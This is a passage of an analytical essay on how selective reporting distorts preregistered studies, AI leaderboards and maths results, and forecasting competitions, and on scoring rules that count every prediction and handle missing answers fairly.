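Preregistration has the same problem. A dated plan proves that a researcher had a hypothesis by a certain date, but it doesn't show how many other plans she filed. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes researchers who register one experiment, repeat it until it gives the result they want, and report only that run. He calls it "overissuing" when researchers register many nearly identical experiments and report only the successful ones. If there is no real effect, 20 such registrations work like 20 shotgun entries, and at the usual 5% threshold at least one will probably succeed. Journal reviewers see one genuinely dated plan and don't know about the other 19.

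Yamada expects rich laboratories to find it easiest to reveal only the predictions that came true, because each additional experiment costs money. Registering 20 different analyses of the same data would be cheaper.

A researcher can also finish the experiment first and then register a plan that fits the results. Yamada calls this PARKing, for "pre-registering after the results are known". A laboratory researcher can do this because she decides when to collect her data and can forge the dates on the files, whereas everyone knows when the votes in an election were counted. As a remedy, Yamada proposes that journals send the registered protocol to an independent laboratory, which would run the experiment without knowing who designed it.

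Many registered studies are still not public years later. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, by Ensinck and Lakens, followed up 169 studies on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a large public registry. After at least four years, the researchers who had registered them had publicly shared 104 (61.5%). Most of those who explained why a study was missing gave practical reasons, such as lack of time or a change of job. Null results and rejection by journals were the next most common reasons. Some missing studies may therefore be concealed failures, but readers of the published studies can't tell how many.

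### A registry that keeps every plan in view

Since 2012, the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a stricter registry for studies of supposed psychic abilities. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, one that tests a hypothesis stated in advance, and almost always ask for changes. They then post the plan on a public website, and the researcher cannot alter or withdraw it once testing has begun.

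*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) compared the registry's studies with papers from the same journals and period that had not been preregistered. (Watt co-founded the registry.) The registered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, while the other papers supported 95 of 204, or 46.6%. Because several hypotheses can depend on the same data, Wiseman and Watt also counted whole experiments. At least one hypothesis was supported in 14 of the 42 registered experiments and in 59 of the 93 others.

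These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show how much of the gap registration caused. Researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may also have run larger or more careful experiments. Registration also has more than one effect, since it fixes the analysis in advance and makes failures visible.

If unpublished failures alone explained the gap, there would be about 390 of them. This assumes that the real success rate outside the registry was also 16% and that researchers published every success, in which case the 95 supported hypotheses came from about 594 tested. The 390 would be nearly two unpublished failures for every published hypothesis, which seems a lot for such a small field. Other causes probably contributed, such as choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data.

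Of 53 confirmatory plans in the registry, 38 had results, eight had no reported results yet, five had been discontinued, and two are unaccounted for in the paper. The missing results can't explain the gap. If the 15 plans without results had each tested as many hypotheses as the others, and all of those hypotheses had succeeded, the registry's success rate would still have been only about 40%.

Even 16% is surprisingly high. If psychic abilities don't exist and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, only about five of the 100 hypotheses should have succeeded. Counting all the missing hypotheses as failures lowers the rate only to about 11%. Wiseman and Watt mention possible faults in the experiments, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up the answer through their ordinary senses. A registry can do little about such faults, because the person who makes the prediction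 also produces the outcome.

Wiseman and Watt suggest that registration helps only when the registry scrutinises plans and keeps them public. They cite an earlier comparison in mainstream psychology, where studies on ordinary registries and unregistered studies both had success rates of around 68%. Their explanation is plausible, but the two comparisons come from different fields and differ in other ways.

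### What a complete register needs

A register has to verify who each predictor is. Otherwise, one person can open twelve accounts and commit to a different election winner in each. Identity checks don't stop twelve friends from each picking a different winner and sharing the credit, so the register should also record who works together. A fee for each entry would make the trick more expensive.

The register has to publish how many commitments each predictor has made and which question each one concerns. If it left out the questions, someone who had published twelve hashes and revealed only one could claim that the other eleven were about something else.

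Predictions are hard to count. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020), two people independently counted the hypotheses in each of 106 plans, and their counts agreed only 14% of the time. A form that accepts one answer to one question would avoid most of this problem.

If a predictor uses a computer program, the register also needs a rule for counting repeated runs. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers test AI trading programs, counts every result the researcher could have selected. A researcher who runs 12 versions of a program five times each is choosing among 12 results when comparing the versions' averages, but among 60 when picking the best single run. By the same logic, a predictor who runs a program 60 times has made one prediction if they commit to one answer before the event, but 60 if they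 commit to all the answers and choose among them afterwards.

The register has to open predictions automatically at a deadline, whether or not the predictor cooperates. The OSF already does this for studies by making registrations public after a four-year embargo, and Ensinck and Lakens note that this reveals many more of them. A register that holds only a hash has nothing to open, so the predictor must also deposit the file. Predictors who worry that the register's staff will read the file early could encrypt it and divide the key among several organisations, so that no single one could open it before the deadline.

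The people who run the register, not the predictor, should then score the predictions. Wiseman and Watt cite findings that in around a third of preregistered clinical trials, the main outcome in the published paper differs from the one in the plan.

If a file is missing, unreadable or doesn't match its hash, the register should give it the worst possible score. A milder penalty would reward hiding mistakes. Suppose that the register uses the Brier score and gives every unopened forecast a loss of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. An ignorant predictor could commit to 100% "heads" on every toss of a coin and open only the forecasts that came true. Its average loss would be

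0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125,

half the loss of someone who honestly said 50% each time. Hiding a forecast can never help if it always costs 1, the maximum loss. The penalty can be this harsh because the predictor already knows the outcome when it decides what to hide, unlike someone who leaves a competition question unanswered in advance.

If the stock-tip fraudster had to register all 1,024 ten-week sequences under his own name, his complete record would contain 5,120 correct calls and 5,120 wrong ones. He could still send his letters without registering anything, so registration would protect the recipients only if they knew that an unregistered run of successes is very weak evidence of skill.

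## Publishing the best of many private tests of AI systems

An AI developer usually has several versions of a new model and can test them all before announcing anything. If it publishes only the best score, readers are in the same position as the recipient of the stock-tip letters, because they don't know how many versions the developer tested.

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Each measured score includes random error, and the typical size of that error is called the standard error. The best of the 27 scores will on average be two standard errors above the true level. A single test would score that high only about 2% of the time. The developer can therefore announce an impressive score even though no version is better than the others.

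### The private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j).

The published score is 1000 + (400/ln 10) × ln θ. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

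*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The site removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers collected about 5,800 contests themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. The attributions are approximate because models can misidentify their maker. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

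Meta then made one model public, and it entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. But that entry was not the version of Llama 4 that people could download, which scored much worse, as The Decoder reported. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

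### How many points selection adds

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests many versions and keeps the best. In their main text, testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for ten versions. The result depends mostly on how much the versions really differ, and the researchers had to assume the size of that difference.

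Luck alone adds much less. With n votes, the standard error is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that picking the best of 50 identical versions gains 17.7 points, but their approximation is too high for so few versions. The exact expected gain is 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. LMArena's own simulation gave about 11, according to its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. With 27 identical versions, the expected gain is 13 points, enough to make a model that should win half its votes appear to win 52%.

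Real versions differ, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score among 27 versions is on average 42 points above the mean. The share of this gain that comes from luck is

noise variance / (noise variance + true variance) = 40 / (40 + 400) = 9%,

or about four points. The other 38 points are a real difference between the chosen version and the average one.

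The researchers also tried this on the live site with Cohere's own models. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which ran the site, correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, and the 17-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

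### The operators' reply and the later policy

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators mainly object that the simulation doesn't distinguish choosing a better model from benefiting from noise. They consider choosing a better model part of what a benchmark is for, and they expect the benefit from noise to disappear as new votes come in.

New votes do reduce the advantage that comes from noise. Suppose 27 identical versions of a model receive 3,000 votes each and the one with the highest score is published. Its expected advantage is 13 points, which falls to less than eight after 2,000 new votes. If the site discards the old votes, the expected advantage disappears immediately.

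Their argument about choosing a better model is convincing for someone deciding which model to use, if the developer releases the version it tested, but less so for someone comparing developers. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test many versions. "Better" also means better at winning votes on this site, and Meta's customised entry shows how much that can differ from the quality of the released product.

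The two sides disagree about whether access was fair. LMArena says that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew they could test privately.

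Private tests also supply developers with users' questions. Cohere raised the share of questions it collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by testing three versions instead of one. To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained a small model with different proportions of Arena data. Without Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on questions taken from the site. When Arena data made up 70% of the training data, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the improvement seems to have been specific to Arena's questions. LMArena objects that the experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, whereas the real leaderboard uses new questions and human votes.

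Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms. The site should publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a provider can test privately, perhaps to three at a time. It should retire proprietary and open models at equal rates, show users more of the models whose scores are still uncertain, and list every model it removes. They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, but the official list of retired models included only 47.

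The operators have adopted some of this. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site keeps a public list of retired models. If a developer tested a model privately before releasing it, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Developers may still test several versions, see the results in private, and withdraw a version before its test is complete. A later copy of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms.

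The preliminary label deals with luck, but it doesn't show how many versions the developer tried. Arena could publish that number next to each score without revealing anything about the unreleased models.

### Self-reported results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both models solved the same five of the six problems. According to Willison (2025), Google appears to have taken part officially and OpenAI did not. OpenAI said the organisers had invited it only to a version of the contest using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and it had declined. In the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company reported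 that three former medallists had graded each proof and agreed on the scores.

In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's graders objected to companies describing their results as "officially graded", because consulting a few individual graders is different from going through the contest's own marking process. The grader wanted someone outside the companies to set the conditions and publish them. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped.

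The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, responded with a series of posts on method. He warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity, because it can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a system receives and on how people report the results. He used the contest as an example. Students get four and a half hours a day for three problems, with only pen and paper, and may not talk to each other or to their team leader.

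AI systems often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Scientific American compares this to several students working separately and handing in the best paper. This seems acceptable if the system chooses before the marking, as CASP groups do when they generate thousands of models and submit five, although the reported result should include the cost of all the attempts. The problem arises when people choose after the marking. If a system had a 30% chance of a gold medal on each run, ten runs would produce at least one gold 97% of the time. Outsiders couldn't check whether Google and OpenAI each made only one official attempt, and a company whose model did badly could have stayed silent.

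### First Proof, with and without a referee

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has tested AI on research problems under two very different sets of rules. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten problems from their own research that they had solved but whose solutions they had not published. Anyone could try the problems for a week before the organisers released the solutions. The organisers did not grade the answers or check whether people had helped the AI systems, and participants discussed correctness informally online. A group could try many systems and mention only the one that worked.

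For the second batch, the organisers ran the test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians supplied new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They recorded in advance what was new about each proof and how hard it was.
2. The organisers tried several AI models on the candidate problems, with a 30-minute limit, to remove any that a standard approach or a nearby published result would settle.
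3. They accepted four AI systems, all built on publicly available models, and ran each on the ten chosen problems. The systems had 24 hours and no human help.
4. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each answer to two or three expert referees, from a pool of 30.
5. They published every answer, referee report, log and cost.

The referees rated answers as in a journal review. A pass meant that a proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

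| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | No answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | $1,014 |

Together, the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems. That figure counts the best of four answers to each problem, chosen by referees who could recognise a correct proof. The best single system passed on six, and the average was 4.25. Someone planning to use one system should expect a result closer to these two figures than to seven. If one developer had run all four systems in private and published only the best answer to each problem, readers would have seen the seven solved problems but could not have worked out the average.

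The full record also includes the technical failures. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers think it might well have solved that problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did so in a separate retry and ProofCouncil was built mainly on the same model. Momus also had technical faults during its run. Because the organisers reported what happened, readers can count ProofCouncil's result as six out of ten or six out of nine, depending on whether they think its users would face the same errors.

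*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported the results in *Nature*. The headline's comparison is unfair to the AI systems. The test included only problems that their authors had already solved, so humans were guaranteed ten out of ten. The preliminary tests also made the set harder for AI by removing two candidate problems. The results therefore don't show how often these systems would solve a typical research problem.

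The requirement that models be public also kept out some of the strongest systems, such as Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Castelvecchi notes that OpenAI was the only large company to take part. The second batch reliably shows how four public systems performed in June 2026, but AI has advanced considerably since then.

### What 4,000 problems add to 372 results

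On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the 372 were among about 4,000 problems the company had posed, mostly with a single prompt each.

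The success rate was therefore about 372/4,000, or 9.3%. Counting only complete solutions would lower it. A mathematician with a problem similar to those 4,000 should expect a result about one time in eleven, but a reader who knew only about the 372 successes might expect the model to solve almost any problem. The rate could be quite different for other problems, or if the model had many attempts at each one.

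However, the 3,628 failures don't weaken any of the successful proofs. A proof gives reasons for its conclusion, and anyone with the necessary knowledge can check whether each step follows. If all the steps are sound, the theorem is true, however many attempts the model needed. A correct prediction about a coin toss includes no reasons to check, so a judge has to ask how many other predictions the person made.

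This difference depends on how well the referees check the proofs. Suppose a developer submits 372 correct proofs and 3,628 faulty ones, and the referees accept 1% of the faulty ones. About 36 faulty proofs would get through, making up 9% of those accepted. If the developer had submitted only 28 faulty proofs with the same 372 correct ones, the expected number of faulty proofs accepted would be less than one. A developer who makes many attempts can therefore exploit weak refereeing much as someone who makes shotgun predictions exploits chance.

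Such mistakes can be hard to spot. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof for Problem 5 but cited a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had difficulty isolating the error. For Problem 4, the same system cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem.

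A proof written in Lean removes most of this risk because a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *... and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For those results, the number of failed attempts hardly matters for judging whether the theorem is true, but it still matters for estimating what the model can do next.

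### What developers should report

A developer that publishes a success rate or a leaderboard score should report:

- every version it tested and every run it made, including private ones, and how it chose the result it announced;
- the computing cost and any human help;
- every problem that someone removed, with the reason and whether they had already seen the model's answer;
- technical failures and retries;
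- all failed attempts, with partial progress counted separately from complete solutions.

A full disclosure can be short. For ProofCouncil's result in First Proof, it would list ten problems, one run, no human help, a cost of $3,186, six passes, one answer needing major revisions, two rejections, and one problem lost to a service error. A developer that wants to keep its unreleased models secret could still publish how many it tested and the range of their scores.

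A developer can leave its other attempts out of a report on a verified proof without weakening the theorem, but it should include them if it presents the proof as evidence of its model's ability. A single proof shows only that the model can solve that problem. If one developer posed 4,000 problems and another posed 400, they could publish the same 372 results, but the second would have a far more reliable model.

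After the second batch, First Proof planned a less formal experiment with new problems and asked participants for full transcripts and a record of the resources they used. These make submitted answers easier to judge, but participants can still leave out runs without the organisers knowing. Once problems are public, a developer can test its model on them as often as it likes before announcing anything. Organisers who want a reliable count of attempts have to run the systems themselves while the problems are still secret.

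## Skipping questions and judging only some outcomes

A competitor often knows which questions it would do badly on and can leave them unanswered. Unlike a developer who leaves failed runs out of an announcement, it makes that choice before seeing the results. Judges can also leave out part of the record by checking predictions only after something dramatic has happened.

### Withholding the hard cases

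In biomedical image competitions, programs analyse medical scans, for example by outlining a liver. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 150 of these competitions, held up to the end of 2016 and containing 549 tasks. For 82% of the tasks, the organisers did not say how they handled missing results. Only 38% of the tasks had a published final ranking, so this omission did not always affect a winner.

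The researchers then re-ranked the programs in 56 outlining tasks from 2015. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the program's region and the expert's, divided by the combined size of the two regions. A perfect outline scores 1. They ranked the programs by average score. Of the 419 programs that had not won, 25% would have come first if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results. In five of the 56 tasks, any team could have come first by withholding its poorest cases.

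These figures are probably upper limits, because they seem to assume that a team can tell exactly which of its results are poorest and that its rivals submit everything. Teams can certainly spot some bad results, such as a liver in three pieces. The rankings were also fragile. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if the right test image had been removed for every team.

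Forecasting competitions have the same weakness if they average the Brier score over only the questions each predictor answers. Suppose there are five easy yes/no questions and five hard ones. Predictor A averages a loss of 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.20 on the hard ones. Predictor B is worse at both and would average 0.08 and 0.25, but answers only the easy ones.

| Rule for a missing answer | A, who answers all ten | B, who answers the five easy ones |
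|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the average | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Count it as a forecast of 50% | 0.125 | 0.165 |
| Use a reference forecast (loss of 0.22 on the hard questions) | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Give the worst possible score, 1 | 0.125 | 0.540 |

B wins only under the first rule. Under that rule, answering a question helps a predictor only if the expected loss, q(1 − q), is below its current average. A predictor with an average of 0.09 should therefore skip every question it gives a probability between 10% and 90%, even if it knows the probability exactly. A forum post co-written by Nuño Sempere makes the same point with a narrower range, which for this predictor would be 30% to 70%. Skipping those questions lowers the average, so more questions become worth skipping, until the predictor answers only the one it is most sure about.

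Skipped questions can distort scores even when nobody intends them to. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, averages the Brier score over the questions with a valid forecast. If a program crashed more often on hard questions, this kind of average would make it look more accurate than it is, unless the organisers also required a minimum number of answers. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out that scoring rules don't account for which questions a person chose, and ask whether good and bad forecasters choose differently.

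### Rules for missing answers

Whatever the rule is, predictors should know it before they start. The conference that had hosted about half of the tasks in Maier-Hein's survey required organisers of its 2018 competitions to specify in advance at least 90% of a list of 40 design choices. The list included how to handle missing results.

The simplest rule is to make every answer compulsory. *ForecastBench* (2024), a continuing test of how well AI models predict real events, required every model to answer all 1,000 questions in a round. That is reasonable for software, but the organisers deliberately made the list too long for anyone to complete by hand in the 24 hours allowed. Programs also fail sometimes, so even a competition with compulsory answers needs a rule for missing ones.

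Image competitions typically give a missing result an unfavourable score such as 0, according to *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*. This removes the reason to skip an image, but some measures have no worst score. The Hausdorff distance, for example, which is the largest gap between two outlines, has no upper limit. For such measures, organisers can rank the teams on each image separately and put a missing result last, although Maier-Hein and colleagues found that rankings built up image by image are less stable. CASP's assessors also penalise missing models in the formula they use to combine scores.

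Giving missing answers the worst possible score is very harsh on forecasters who skip a question by accident. With the Brier score, one missing answer in 50 adds almost 0.02 to a good forecaster's average. In autumn 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a gap of about that size between the best AI model on ForecastBench and the superforecasters, a group of people with outstanding forecasting records.

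*Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) suggests a gentler rule for software that crashes. It fills each gap with a blend of the program's own average, m, and the score of a random guess, g, and gives g a weight equal to the share of results that are missing, r. The final average is then

(1 − r)m + r[(1 − r)m + rg] = (1 − r²)m + r²g.

If a program fails on 10% of the cases, its score moves only 1% of the way towards that of a random guess. That seems fair for crashes, but a strategic predictor could skip the hardest tenth of the questions with almost no penalty.

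For yes/no questions under the Brier score, it is better to count a missing answer as 50%. This gives a loss of 0.25, and an honest forecaster's expected loss is never higher than that, so nobody can expect to gain by skipping. The rule works only if predictors have to decide whether to answer before the outcome is known. As the coin-tossing example showed, it rewards people who can hide a prediction after the event. ForecastBench originally used 50% for questions generated from datasets. By August 2026 it was filling missing forecasts with 50% and requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions, as Dominus (2026) describes in *The Copier Line*.

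For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench originally replaced a missing forecast with the crowd's forecast. The organisers acknowledged that this might look too generous, but they didn't want anyone to gain an advantage just by copying prices from the markets' websites. In the table, using a reference forecast for the questions B skipped gives B a loss of 0.150, compared with 0.165 if it had answered all ten. B benefits from knowledge it didn't have, although it could have copied the reference forecast anyway if that was public.

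*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams had to forecast the next day's output of a British wind farm and the solar panels of East England, every day for three months. A team could miss up to five of the 90 daily submissions, and the organisers filled the gaps with forecasts from a benchmark method. Missing a day brought no advantage, because every team had the code for that method and could have submitted the benchmark forecasts itself.

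If the organisers had left missed days out of the average, a team could have cut its average loss by 12% by skipping its five worst days, provided its losses on those days averaged three times its overall average.

Teams could still drop out entirely despite the limit. Only 24 of the 66 teams finished, and those that left had typically done badly in the early stages. The finishers' average score therefore makes the typical entrant look better than it was, though the dropouts don't change who won.

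### When choosing questions is legitimate

When a reference forecast replaces missing answers, predictors can still choose questions where they have an advantage. Suppose the reference forecast is r and the predictor believes the probability is q. The predictor expects to beat the reference by (r − q)² if it answers honestly, and by nothing if it skips. This expected gain equals the penalty, described in the discussion of scoring rules, for reporting r while believing q. Answering honestly never lowers the predictor's expected score, but a predictor with limited time will work on the questions where it disagrees most with the reference.

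Choosing which questions to answer is legitimate if the organisers want to improve a forecast that already exists. An oil specialist who corrects the crowd on oil prices has helped, even if she has no opinion about elections. In the comments on Sempere's post, a developer of the software behind two forecasting platforms defends relative scoring on these grounds, and adds that getting people to forecast at all is a much bigger problem than which questions they pick.

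It is less suitable for finding out who forecasts best overall, or for getting answers to every important question. Correcting a forecast from 60% to 90% has an expected gain of 0.09, but correcting one from 3% to 0% has an expected gain of only 0.0009. One commenter gave the example of whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail within a given period, where the difference between 3% and almost nothing matters a great deal. The commenter had tried paying more for questions that the organisers considered important, which seems sensible.

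Organisers also have to average the gain over all the questions they set. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) multiplies a forecaster's average score, where zero is average performance, by the share of questions answered. Someone who answers only one question out of 100, but brilliantly, therefore gets a hundredth of that answer's score. If the organisers averaged over only the answered questions, the best strategy would again be to answer a single question, this time the one where the reference looks most wrong.

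ForecastBench now adjusts scores for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. On market questions in its main ranking, it subtracts the market's own Brier score. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts and found that the average forecaster did better relative to the market when the market was less certain. The difference between the most and least certain questions was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. A forecaster could therefore improve its adjusted score by choosing uncertain questions. The superforecasters had not benefited from this, since correcting for their mix of questions improved their score by only 0.0006.

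### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior skill. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, and forecasters have to choose between being honest and looking skilled.

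Suppose a river has a 10% chance of flooding each year and nobody can know more than that. One forecaster says 10% every year and another says 100%. Their Brier scores are:

| Forecast | Year with a flood | Year without a flood | Average over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

A judge who looks only at floods gives the alarmist a perfect score, even though the alarmist's loss over the full record is ten times the honest forecaster's.

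Counting the dry years for less, instead of ignoring them, doesn't solve the problem. Lerch and colleagues cite a theorem by Gneiting and Ranjan about multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. If the true probability density is g(y), the forecast with the best expected score is

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

This differs from g unless the weight is the same for every outcome that can happen. For a yes/no event with probability q, and weights w₁ if it happens and w₀ if it doesn't, the best report is

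p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

If a flood year counts nine times as much as a dry year, a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 10% should report 50%. If dry years aren't counted at all, the forecaster should report 100%.

The effect also appears when forecasters know a good deal. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. Each was the sum of a part that an ideal forecaster knows and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. A deliberately bad "extremist" added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Its mean squared error over all outcomes was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was 1.61 and the ideal forecaster's was 2.12. When the predictable part was large enough, the ideal forecaster had the lower error on extreme outcomes too, so the dilemma is worst for events that are hard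 to predict.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why good forecasts look biased when judges group them by outcome. Suppose a supermarket forecasts average sales for each product. Every forecast is above zero, so every product that sold nothing had too high a forecast, even if all the forecasts were as good as possible. Products with unusually high sales will mostly have had forecasts that were too low. Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead. For example, the products forecast to sell five should sell about five on average.

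### Concentrating on extremes without discarding cases

Judges who care mainly about floods can select cases by what people knew beforehand. They could score every day when the river was already high, or every day when a reference forecast gave at least a 20% chance of flooding, including days when no flood followed. Honest reports remain optimal on each selected day if the forecasters also had this information. Selecting days by each competitor's own forecast works for checking whether its probabilities are accurate, but less well for ranking, because a competitor could avoid being scored by staying just below the cutoff. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) sorts questions by how uncertain the consensus forecast was and how much the forecasting systems disagreed, without using the outcomes.

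The other remedy keeps every case and puts the weight on the possible values of the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability F(z) that the river will stay at or below each height z. If the river actually reaches y, the threshold-weighted score is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the river stayed at or below z and 0 otherwise. At each height, the squared term is just the Brier score for the question "will the river stay at or below z?" Judges can set w(z) to 1 above flood level and 0 below it, so that only the questions about dangerous heights count. Since they fix the weights before knowing the outcome, honesty is still the best policy. A forecaster who predicts a flood in a dry year is penalised at every dangerous height it said the river would exceed.

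In Lerch's simulation, this score restored the right order, giving the ideal forecaster 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better). But a forecaster who ignored the predictable part scored 0.019, so the score barely rewarded using it. In further simulations, statistical tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecast than tests using ordinary scores.

The choice of scoring method can change whether AI or physics-based models appear to predict extreme weather better. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the European weather centre's physics-based model with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. When they counted only the records that occurred, the physics-based model generally did best. Under a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts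 false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer range.

The physics model missed 47% of the heat records, and 65% of the records it predicted didn't happen. Aurora, an AI model, missed 73%, but only 29% of its predicted records were false alarms. The weighted measure penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size on the other side of the threshold, so it favours Aurora, which predicted fewer records. When Biegert and colleagues separated calibration errors from the information in the forecasts, they found that the models had roughly the same amount of information about extremes.

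So the weighted measure is not a neutral replacement, especially for users who fear misses more than false alarms. Probabilities would serve them better than the single values these models gave. If an unprepared city loses nine times as much in a flood as it would by preparing needlessly, it should prepare whenever the chance of a flood, q, is above 10%, since 9q is then greater than 1 − q. The city can apply that rule to honest forecasts, so forecasters don't need to exaggerate.

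### What a full record has to contain

Full-record scoring covers every prediction and every question, with a fixed rule for missing answers. It removes the reward for skipping questions and for always predicting disaster, but only if whoever wrote the questions didn't know the answers. A columnist who predicts a financial crisis every year leaves no list of the years without one. If a judge compiles the questions later from news reports, crises will be over-represented, because newspapers seldom report the absence of a crisis. Tests that ask about past events as if they were still in the future need to guard against this bias. For the same reason, organisers who cancel an ambiguous question should cancel it for everyone, preferably before they know which answer would have been judged correct.

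A full record also has to be long if the events are rare, because the Brier score barely penalises small misreports near certainty. If each question has a 1% chance of "yes", a forecaster who says 1% would need about 1,600 independent questions to beat one who always says 0% by two standard errors. The logarithmic score would give the second forecaster an infinite penalty at the first "yes", after 100 questions on average.

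## Tuning predictions to the scoring formula

Even when a competition scores every question, predictors can gain by misreporting their beliefs if the scoring formula is improper. A formula is improper if reporting something other than what you believe can give you the best expected score. Organisers usually adopt such formulas for sensible reasons, such as making results easier to understand or encouraging new methods.

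### Credit for near misses in FluSight

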